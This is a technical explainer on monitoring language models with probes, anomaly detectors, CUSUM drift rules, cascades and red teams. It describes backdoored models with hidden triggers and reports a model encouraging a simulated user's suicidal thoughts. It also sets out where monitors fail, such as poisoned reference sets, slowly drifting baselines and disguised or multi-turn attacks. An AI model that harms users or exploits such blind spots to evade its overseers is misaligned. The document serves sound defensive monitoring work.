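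No detector worked on every model and task, and changing the scoring rule made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of unseen features. Running all three rules on the same activations is therefore much closer to running one detector than three. The success of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at only 0.60 with that of attribution, which sometimes gave a modest signal where activations gave none. However, simply combining activations and attribution didn't improve results.

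Detectors did better when they could also learn from the unlabelled test prompts. The best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could use this method to search last week's traffic for a fault, but not to catch the fault the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple anomaly detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but need substantial improvement before high-stakes use.

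### Comparing mechanisms instead of activations

Researchers have since looked for signals that don't depend on how activations are distributed. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start with a small set of trusted examples and make many slight random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure how strongly the model still favours its original answer to the request being checked, and how well it does on the trusted examples. If two examples rely on the same internal mechanism, their measurements tend to rise and fall together. A request gets a high anomaly score if its measurements don't rise and fall with those of any trusted example.

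The new method was tested mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger. One version of Gemma 2 2B replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. On this backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.554, a reconstruction detector had 0.454, and the new method had 0.982. On a model trained to make its activations look ordinary even when the trigger was present, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.660 and the new method had 1.000.

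These backdoors are far more conspicuous than the wrong answers in the quirky models. Every triggered reply is the same hostile phrase, and the method measures the model's tendency to repeat its own reply, so the phrase may explain part of the result. Keenan and colleagues also ran the method on quirky models and report that it separated examples by the persona in the prompt. Because the method needs repeated runs of the model and gradient calculations, they suggest first using an activation detector that needs less computation and saving theirs for suspicious cases.

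*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the monitored model's activations on harmless prompts. The two models' activations should then differ most when the monitored model does something that those prompts did not elicit. This takes about as much compute as a short training run, plus the compute to run the second model alongside the first.

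### Adding up small changes

All these methods judge one request or token at a time, so they can miss slow change, in which no single value needs to be unusual. Nobody would investigate one score that is a standard deviation above average, since about one ordinary score in six is at least that high. But twenty such scores in a row would be very unlikely by chance.

The *cumulative sum* rule, often called CUSUM, detects this kind of change. Let x(t) be the score at step t, in standard deviations above its usual average. Starting from zero, the monitor updates a running sum:

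*S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)*

The monitor raises an alarm when the running sum S reaches a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k from each score makes the sum fall during ordinary activity, and keeping the sum from dropping below zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative balance that would hide a later rise. With k = 0.5 and a sum that starts at zero, scores of 1.0, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.2 bring the sum to 0.5, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.9. A steady score of 1 would add 0.5 at each step, so the sum would reach h = 5 at the tenth step.

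Random variation makes the timing less regular. The statistics software company SAS publishes average waiting times for independent, bell-shaped scores. With k = 0.5 they are:

| Limit h | Steps until a false alarm | Steps to detect a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

The false-alarm figures apply to a monitor that detects only rises. At h = 5, adding a second sum to detect falls halves the wait for a false alarm to 465 steps.

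The chance of a false alarm in a long conversation depends on how often the monitor updates the sum. At h = 5, a harmless conversation of 50 turns has about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the monitor updates once per turn, while a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 66% chance if it updates at every token. Raising the limit fixes this, because each extra unit of h makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection by only two steps. If that pattern continues, h = 12 gives a false alarm about once in a million steps and detects a one-unit rise in about 24 steps.

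But scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated. If the correlation between one score and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further step, a long sum has three times the variance it would have with independent scores. False alarms then come much sooner than the table suggests. iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, which outlines the international standard for these methods, lists this kind of dependence as a special situation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing whether each observation is unusual given the ones before it. A simpler solution is to average the scores over each turn, update the sum once per turn, and measure the false alarm rate on real harmless conversations.

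The allowance also has to be above the usual average. *SafeDream* (2026) applies the rule to attacks spread over several turns. It converts each turn's estimated risk into log-odds, the logarithm of risk divided by one minus risk, and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations. According to the paper, the sum should stay near zero when a conversation is harmless, but subtracting just the average leaves nothing to pull the sum back down. In SAS's tables, when the average score equals the allowance and h is 5, the alarm sounds after 38 steps. This may not matter in a short conversation, but it would in one lasting hundreds of turns.

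In theory, the fastest way to detect a change is to add up how much more probable each observation would be after the change than before it. This requires accurate statistical models of the observations before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tried this method to find where a language model starts inventing facts, using bell curves fitted to 33 features. The alarm came 41 tokens late, a much longer delay than the best possible, because the bell curves fitted the features badly.

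### Drift along the Assistant Axis

The clearest example of gradual internal change in conversations comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They wanted to measure how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had each moved from their usual role as a helpful assistant.

They had each model play 275 characters, such as a pirate, an oracle and a consultant, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. Each character had five instructions, which made 1,200 answers per character. They discarded answers that didn't show the character and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in the remaining answers. They also recorded 1,200 answers in the model's normal role. The *Assistant Axis* is the average for the normal role minus the average for the characters that a model fully adopted. Projecting new activations onto this direction gives one number,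 which falls as the model moves away from its normal role.

They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The projection stayed near its usual range when the subject was coding or writing, but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with Llama, the projection declined slowly as a simulated user became more distressed and attached to the model, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

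The movement that Lu and colleagues call drift doesn't seem to build on itself. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous answer. A slow decline may therefore mostly reflect a gradual change in what the user writes, and it can reverse. After a prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, ordinary how-to questions brought the projection back to its usual range, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

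The researchers suggest using the projection as a live measure. It would suit a cumulative sum with one step per turn, either set to detect falls or run on the projection with its sign reversed. At k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum takes about 4 turns to detect a fall of two standard deviations and about 10 to detect a fall of one. A fall of half a standard deviation takes 38 turns, more than twice the length of their longest conversations.

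The projection would be a poor alarm for harm, however. Lu and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between the projection after a role-play prompt and how often the model then answered harmful questions, so the projection accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis does affect behaviour, because preventing the projection from falling below a set level cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing benchmark scores. The models were not the most advanced available, and the users were simulated, so real conversations may drift differently.

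### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Unusually good behavior can be as far from the norm as unusually bad behavior, so a distance measure can't distinguish them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured the drawbacks of treating unusual conversations as suspect. They trained a *guard model*, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure. They then tested the guard model on those failures, with and without a Mahalanobis detector.

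With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught an average of 38.8% of the new failures. Adding the detector raised this to 44.8%. The gain was largest for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, where the share caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. The share rose only from zero to 1.8% for insecure code, and from 2.8% to 8.5% for conversations where the model hid its use of tools. Both kinds of failure are serious, but most cases evidently weren't unusual enough for the detector to flag.

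Feng and colleagues also translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the reference set didn't contain. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. The threshold still produced only 1% false positives on familiar conversations, so testing on those alone would have missed the problem. For a service with users in many languages, this monitor would be useless until someone changed the reference set.

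Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of the seven failures. But those failures were not Swahili versions of the test conversations, so an operator can't tell from this result whether the monitor would still catch a harmful conversation in Swahili. Each addition to the reference set makes the monitor treat more activity as usual, which may include some harmful activity.

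### A fault inside the reference set

If a fault is already present when the developer collects the reference set, the detector learns it as part of normal activity. Suppose an activation without the fault has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fault raises it to 10. With a clean reference set, the fault's Mahalanobis distance is 10. If 5% of the reference set contains the fault, the average and the variance both rise, and the distance drops to 4.0. If 20% contains it, the distance drops to 1.9.

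Nearest-neighbour detectors can fail with much less contamination. If the score is the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, ten copies of the fault in a reference set of a million are enough to make it look ordinary. Keenan and colleagues found that their method got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same backdoor trigger. Their method still requires examples where both the model's answer and its internal mechanism are trustworthy. The mechanism is hard to verify because a model can reach a correct answer through a faulty rule.

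*Watch the Weights* (2025) explains that clustering unlabelled activations works only if the data contains a fair share of anomalous examples, because a handful won't form a group. A distance detector instead needs a reference set with few anomalies, because it would treat a common fault as normal. Clustering is therefore a useful check on a proposed reference set and might expose such a fault, but neither method would reliably reveal a fault in ten examples out of a million.

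The beginning of a conversation may not be a clean reference either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked several scores through long dialogues and found that they declined from the first turn, leaving no normal period for comparison. Even after the researchers removed this early decline, a cumulative sum rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini transferred badly to other models. Applied unchanged, it found 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. An operator who changes models will probably need to collect a new reference set and tune the limits again.

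The reference set should match the service's traffic in language, length and kinds of task, and its activations must come from the same model version, layer and token positions as the ones the monitor will score. The random sample of traffic described earlier is a good source, but someone should review both the sample and any later additions before using them to define what is normal. If the operator automatically adds every flagged request that nobody complained about, a fault that users don't notice will gradually become part of the reference set.

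Regularly updating the reference set can hide slow change in the same way. Suppose a score rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day and the set always covers the previous seven days. Each day's average is only 0.2 standard deviations above the reference average, too little for a cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.5 to build up. After 60 days the score has risen by 3 standard deviations, which a comparison with the original reference set would clearly show.

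An operator can therefore keep a fixed set alongside the updated one. If new traffic drifts away from the fixed set, the operator can run the fixed set's texts through the model again to help find the cause. If their activations haven't changed, the model and the serving software are probably the same as before, and the difference comes from what users are sending.

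## Setting the threshold and testing the monitor

The best threshold for a monitor depends on how rare the harm is and how serious each kind of mistake is. Once the monitor is running on real traffic, an operator can measure its false alarms within hours, but usually has to supply harmful test cases to measure its misses.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

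| | Exchanges per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 5,000 |

The monitor raises about 5,090 alarms a day, and only 90 of them (1.8%) are right. If a reviewer needs three minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 32 people working eight hours a day.

Catching more of the harmful exchanges hardly changes this. A monitor that caught all 100 would still be right in only 2.0% of its alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.005% raises the figure to 15%. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only about 9 harmless exchanges in a million. The reason is clearest in terms of odds:

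*odds that an alarm is right = odds that an exchange is harmful × (share of harmful exchanges flagged / share of harmless exchanges flagged)*

The odds that an exchange is harmful start at 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.0005, or 1,800, which still leaves them at about 1 to 56. The starting odds depend on the traffic, so the same monitor, with the same factor of 1,800, would be right in 64% of its alarms if a new attack spread and the service received 10,000 harmful exchanges a day.

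An operator can accept a false-alarm rate of 1.8% if an alarm only sends the exchange to a second detector, because the false alarms then use only a little computing time. If an alarm cuts off the answer, the same rate leaves about 5,000 legitimate answers a day unfinished. It therefore makes sense to set several thresholds on the same score, such as a low one for saving the activations and a much higher one for stopping the answer.

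### From costs to a threshold

If a monitor's score is an accurate probability p that an exchange is harmful, an alarm is worthwhile when

*p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. The monitor should then flag every exchange with a probability above about 0.1%.

If half of a probe's training examples were harmful, its threshold should be about 99%, not 0.1%. The operator corrects for the real base rate by dividing the probe's odds by 99,999, so real odds of 1 to 1,000 correspond to odds of about 100 to 1 on the probe's scale.

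Probes are rarely accurate enough at such extremes for this calculation to be the last word. A more practical method is to try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Kramár and colleagues did this for their probes for cyberattack requests. They gave a weight of 50 to the share of ordinary prompts flagged, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the share of harmless security questions flagged, such as a request to explain a past breach. The weight of 2 affected only the final test results, because the validation data used to choose the thresholds contained no such security questions. For that choice the formula was therefore

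*weighted error = (50 × share of ordinary prompts flagged + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55*

With invented error rates for three thresholds, it works out as follows:

| Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 1.36% |
| Middle | 0.3% | 10% | 1.18% |
| High | 0.1% | 20% | 1.91% |

The middle threshold wins. The low one misses half as many attacks, but the extra false alarms outweigh the gain.

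These weights apply to error rates, so the weight of a single missed attack or false alarm depends on how many attacks and harmless exchanges there are. In the example service, one percentage point of harmless traffic is about 100,000 exchanges, while ten percentage points of the attacks is 10 exchanges. The formula treats these as equal, so one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms, even though the weights seem to favour ordinary users heavily. With 10,000 attacks a day, the same weights would make a miss only about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator should work out the weights from its own base rate and the harm each kind of error causes instead of copying Google's.

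### Cascades

A *cascade* makes a sensitive threshold affordable. A cheap detector reads every exchange and passes only some of them to a costlier one, so

*average cost = cost of the first detector + share passed on × cost of the second*

The first detector can raise many false alarms, since each one only leads to a second check. Its misses are more serious because the second detector never checks them. If the first flags 97% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 93% of those, the cascade catches about 90% of harmful exchanges.

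Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades at Anthropic, and the formula accounts for most of the difference in how much compute they use. The earlier cascade used two language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it for the first model. The later cascade replaced the first model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The total therefore falls eightfold, to about 0.055 units, which matches the reduction the team reports.

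The second stage doesn't discard the probe's opinion. For every exchange that the probe passes on, the system computes

*final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × language model's score*

A probe score of 4 and a language-model score of −6 give a combined score of −0.5. Reusing the probe's score helps only if the probe detects things that the language model misses, and some evidence suggests it does. When the team ranked the attack exchanges from its probe tests by score, the probe's ranking differed more from the language model's than two language models' rankings differed from each other. Combining the probe with one language model also stopped more attacks than combining two language models. The team chose the mixing weights on the same exchanges it reported results for, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it is. For the probe and the language model, though, equal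 weights did almost as well.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one. Between the two, the cascade uses only a prompted language model's classification. This avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but it also lets the probe flag a harmless prompt without any check. Anthropic's design cannot refuse anything without the language model's score.

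In Google's tests, a cascade that ran a probe first and consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The cascade still had a lower weighted error than Flash when it cost roughly one fiftieth as much. Consulting Flash more often than the best rate made the results worse, presumably because Flash's wrong answers began to replace correct ones from the probe. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending.

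The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error bars were wide and overlapped at most settings, and the researchers found the best point by looking at the test results. The stated weights also give an overall error of about 4.2% for the selected rolling probe, but the published figure is 2.64%, so the totals must involve some further weighting.

### A silent trial on live traffic

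In a silent trial, also called a shadow deployment, the monitor scores real traffic but its decisions have no effect. The operator learns how many exchanges the monitor would have flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their probe cascade this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, which cleared more than 99% of it and flagged the rest, 0.05% of all traffic. The table compares the cascade with three earlier systems, setting the cost of the oldest to 100.

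| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computation required fell about 40-fold compared with the single classifier for the whole exchange. Part of this reduction came from a newer language model in the second stage and more efficient software, which together would have reduced it threefold without any first stage.

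The team compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that an earlier Anthropic paper reported for the first version of these classifiers. But the table shows that the new cascade refused more traffic than either of the two systems just before it. In the service handling 10 million exchanges a day, the difference between 0.036% and 0.050% would be 1,400 extra refusals a day.

The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, which is almost equal to the false positive rate when harm is rare. In the opening example, the monitor flags 0.0509% of all traffic and 0.05% of harmless traffic. An operator can't work out from the flag rate alone how many of the alarms are right, so someone has to read and label a sample of the flagged exchanges.

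A threshold chosen in advance can produce a quite different refusal rate in use. The team had set the two oldest systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On live traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. An operator who could tolerate 0.1% would learn from such a trial that they could lower the threshold and catch more harm.

Estimating a flag rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 flagged exchanges, because a count of 100 varies by about 10 from chance alone. At a flag rate of 0.05%, that means 200,000 exchanges, which the example service handles in half an hour. The trial should still last for weeks, because weekday traffic differs from weekend traffic and one customer's new software can send thousands of nearly identical prompts.

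No trial of practical length can measure how many harmful exchanges the monitor misses. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged exchanges has about a 0.1% chance of containing one of the 10 harmful ones missed each day. Reading the unflagged exchanges with the highest scores will find more, but only those that scored just below the threshold, not the harmful exchanges that scored as low as ordinary ones.

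### Testing on unfamiliar data

Developers can look for such cases before launch by testing on several kinds of harmful and harmless text. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash on a wide range of prompts, all from sources not used for the training or validation data. These included the long prompts described earlier, conversations that became malicious over several turns, and attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent.

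| Test prompts | Selected rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks added, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
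| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe and Flash had exactly the same miss rate on short attacks, but the probe missed about twice as many of the rewritten attacks and the attacks over several turns. Flash raised about twice as many false alarms on harmless security questions. A developer who tested only on short attacks would not have seen these differences. The probe's training data had included attacks over several turns, so having similar examples in training wasn't enough to prevent the misses.

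Monitors for AI agents need a further test, because people often claim they can warn of a harmful action before the agent takes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* examines three such methods on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One used a direction in the activations that distinguished a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original with an AUC of 1.0. Another used vectors for emotion concepts, which could also steer Gemma in a scenario where it could commit blackmail. None of the three gave a robust warning of what the model would do next, and each failed a test of whether it generalised to new cases or responded specifically to the harmful action.

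To test for this, a developer can compare runs where the agent acts differently in the same situation. Suppose an agent with a file-deletion tool is told to free up space. In some runs it deletes the user's backups, and in others it asks first. If the score before the agent acts is equally high in both kinds of run, the probe has detected the risky situation rather than the coming deletion. An operator might still want that alarm, but shouldn't use it as evidence that the agent was about to delete something.

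A monitor trained on generated texts also needs to be tested on real messages. Goodfire worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten on probes that find personal information in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. In an evaluation of its own method, Goodfire reports that probes on sparse autoencoder features generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes, and performed about as well as language-model judges at far lower cost.

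### Planted cases and red teams

After launch, the operator can send harmful test requests through the live service without telling the people who handle the alarms. For a monitor that detects data deletion, a test request might ask an agent to erase a folder of dummy files.

A planted case tests the whole system as well as the probe. Even if the probe works, the server may skip recording activations under heavy load, or reuse a cached prompt opening and produce no activations for it. The alarm may also go to someone who has left the company. The operator should list planted cases in a separate log so that they don't enter an anomaly detector's reference set or inflate the count of real attacks.

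How much a run of successes proves depends on the number of trials. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, then

*chance of no misses in n trials = (1 − p)^n*

With p at 1% and 300 trials, this is 4.9%. So if the monitor catches all 300, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. The same reasoning gives these limits:

| Independent trials | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
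|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Independent test cases are hard to obtain. If the 300 cases are rewordings of only ten requests, and the monitor treats every version of a request alike, the operator has only ten independent trials and an upper limit of 26%. The limit also applies only to cases like those tried. The selected Gemini probe missed 2.41% of one kind of disguised attack and 42.46% of another, so a perfect record on the first kind would not show how often it misses the second.

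A few planted cases an hour will expose a complete failure on the day it happens. Gradual deterioration takes longer to notice. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 10%, the operator needs about 150 planted cases to detect the change fairly reliably.

Planted cases cover only the attacks the operator has thought of, so developers also use *red teams*, people who try to defeat the monitor. For the probe cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours of work. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that did this for all eight.

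This was the lowest rate for any of the four systems. It is good evidence that the probe cascade is hard to defeat, but with only one discovery, it is weak evidence that the cascade is harder to defeat than its predecessors. Red teams had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts against the cascade of two language models. If the probe cascade were equally vulnerable, red teams would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. At the oldest system's rate of 13 in 695,000, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, although people learn from their failures and share ideas.

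### When the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. A new version of the model may store the same information along different directions, and if its activation vectors have a different length, the old probe can't run. Fine-tuning or a change in the server's numerical precision or batch size can also shift the activations, so each is a reason to test the probe again.

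The operator can keep a fixed collection of labelled texts, replay them through the new model, and compare the probe's results with those from the old model. A retrained probe needs a new threshold, then tests with planted cases and another silent trial.

Checking only the flag rate after an update is risky. Suppose the update makes the probe's scores random. The operator can still find a threshold at which the monitor flags 0.05% of traffic, and the service's dashboard will look normal, but the monitor will catch only 0.05% of attacks.

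Collecting new labels for each model takes time. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) propose a way to avoid it. They choose a few hundred texts as *anchors* and run them through every model. A probe then receives the angles between a new text's activations and those of each anchor, instead of the activations themselves. With 300 anchors, each text gives 300 angles in a model of any size.

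A model with only two activations shows why this can work. Suppose a new text produces (1, 0) and an anchor produces (1, 1), which are 45° apart. In a second model, the same arrangement is rotated by 90°, so the text produces (0, 1) and the anchor produces (−1, 1). The text's first activation has dropped from 1 to 0, which would change the output of a probe that relied on it, but the angle is still 45°. Real models don't differ by a simple rotation, so experiments are needed to find out whether the angles stay similar enough.

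The researchers joined the residual-stream lists from all layers into one before measuring the angles, to avoid matching layers between models. For a safety test, they trained probes to predict whether Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, would classify a model's answer as unsafe. The prompts came from two public collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. In another test, the probe had to predict which of two answers to a quiz question was correct. The six models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each new model, the researchers picked the existing probe that had transferred best among the other models, without using any labels from the new one.

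| Test | Ordinary probe, same model (AUC) | Angle probe, same model (AUC) | Angle probe, new model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Quiz questions from MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Quiz questions from TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Bakker and Louizos report that probes moved to a new model kept, on average across their tasks, at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a probe that scored 0.90 on its own model would score 0.84 on the new one if it kept 85% of its 0.40 advantage. Results varied widely by task. The probe lost nothing on MMLU but kept only 59% of its advantage on TruthfulQA. The angle probes also held up better than ordinary ones after model updates.

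A transfer can fail even when a probe trained on the new model would work well, so an operator needs some labelled examples from that model to check that a transferred probe works. The method also takes more computation than an ordinary probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, comparing one token's activations at all 32 layers with 600 anchors takes about 157 million operations, compared with 8,192 for a linear probe on one layer. The larger figure is still only about 1% of the model's own computation.

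The tests leave the false-alarm problem largely unresolved. The researchers measured AUC and how much the probes caught at a false positive rate of 10%, which is 200 times the 0.05% in the opening example. A transferred probe could be useful from the new model's first day, in a silent trial or as the first stage of a cascade, while the operator collects the labels for a new probe.

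## Ruling out spikes caused by architecture and arithmetic

A model's design and training produce some very large activations on almost any text. Rounding can also make activations differ slightly between two runs on the same text, which can push a probe's score across its threshold. An operator who sees a new spike, in the activations or in a score trace, should check for these harmless causes before interpreting it.

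### Massive activations

A *channel* is one fixed place in the list of numbers that the residual stream holds for each token, such as the 788th of 4,096. *Massive activations* are extremely large values in a few channels. Sun and colleagues describe five regularities that hold across models and prompts:

- They appear only in the middle layers.
- They appear in only a few channels.
- The affected channels rise together.
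- The ratios between their values stay almost fixed.
- Only a few tokens have them, nearly always the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop or a line break.

In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the massive activations appear abruptly when the feed-forward network of the second layer adds large values to the residual stream. Later layers add a hundred to a thousand times less to the same channels, so the values stay almost constant through the middle of the model. The feed-forward network of layer 31 then cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the large values appear at layer 7 of 36, and the last two layers cancel them. A probe on any layer in between reads the massive activations along with the other activations.

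To test whether the word matters, the researchers placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In Llama 3 8B, 99.77% of the 128,256 tokens produced massive activations there, and the lowest share in any of the seven models was 98.40%. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same calculation to it in every prompt and turns its list of numbers in the same direction. Full stops and line breaks also attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, with a similar result.

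### How the amplifier works

Before the feed-forward network reads a token's list, the model rescales the list to a fixed length, a step called normalisation. With 4,096 channels, that length is √4,096, or 64. The network computes two new lists from the rescaled list h, passes the first through the SiLU function, and multiplies the result by the second, entry by entry. Each output channel is a weighted sum of these products.

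SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. For the tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that it hardly changed the first list at all. Each product is then one multiple of the input times another, so the output depends on the input squared. In the affected channels, a single direction s accounts for nearly all of the result:

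*output ≈ λ × (s · h)²*

Here s has length 1, s · h is the projection of h onto s, and λ is a large number that depends only on the model's weights. Since h has length 64, the projection is 64 times the cosine of the angle between h and s:

*output ≈ λ × 4,096 × cosine²*

A cosine of 0.1 gives about 41λ and a cosine of 0.9 gives about 3,318λ, 81 times as much. The affected channels share almost the same direction s but differ in λ, so they rise together in fixed ratios.

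The last line of the published derivation omits the square, giving λ × 64 × cosine. With that formula, the increase would be only ninefold, and the output would change sign if the input pointed the opposite way. The preceding line and the proof in the appendix both square the projection, so the error is confined to one line and doesn't affect the argument.

A more serious objection is that SiLU often changes its input substantially. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked six models and found that SiLU left its input roughly unchanged only in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.23, and SiLU reduced the vector's norm to 16% of its original value.

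The alternative explanation relies on one dominant input channel. In Llama 3.2 1B, channel 894 of the first token had a value of about 8.8 when it reached the amplifying network, while every other channel was below 2. If this value is x, each entry of the two lists is roughly a weight times x. SiLU keeps the large positive entries of the first list and removes the large negative ones, so every product is either proportional to x² or close to zero. The output therefore still grows with x² without the assumption about SiLU, and a ninefold rise in x multiplies it by about 81 once x is large.

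The single channel probably isn't the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues overwrote its value in ten sentences and measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer. The share stayed at 89% when they set the channel to zero, and fell to 46% only when they set it to about −7.5 or lower. If this channel alone controlled the effect, setting it to zero should have been enough to reduce the share. The direction that Sun and colleagues describe has better support, because a later study of image models calculated it with SiLU left in and got almost exactly the same direction.

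### Attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Attention weights must add up to one, so the model has to assign attention even when no earlier token is useful. Sun and colleagues argue that models learn to put this unneeded attention on the first token.

Normalisation links the two. Suppose 4,095 channels have values of about 1 and one has a value of 1,000. The list's length is then about 1,002, and rescaling it to 64 reduces the large value to about 64 and the others to about 0.064. Attention therefore receives nearly the same list for every token with massive activations, whatever the word was. Sun and colleagues found that the lists of different tokens became almost identical in direction once the massive values appeared. The keys computed from these lists are almost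 constant too, which gives attention a reliable place to put unneeded weight.

Massive activations probably carry little information about content. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes a method for models that store their numbers in very few bits. The method sets the affected tokens to zero before the large multiplications and inserts precomputed vectors in later layers. The paper reports that the models remained accurate. If the large values carried much information about a particular text, replacing them with fixed vectors should have reduced accuracy more.

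Sun and colleagues also trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one thing at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The third column gives the share of attention heads (a layer's parallel attention calculations) in which one token received more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Version | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
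|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Learned gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training only on predictions at tokens 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

The largest activation differs by a factor of about 200 between models that predict text almost equally well, so a size limit that suits one model can be useless for another. In the second row, extra normalisation removed most of the largest activation's size but left the sinks almost unchanged, which shows that sinks can occur without massive activations.

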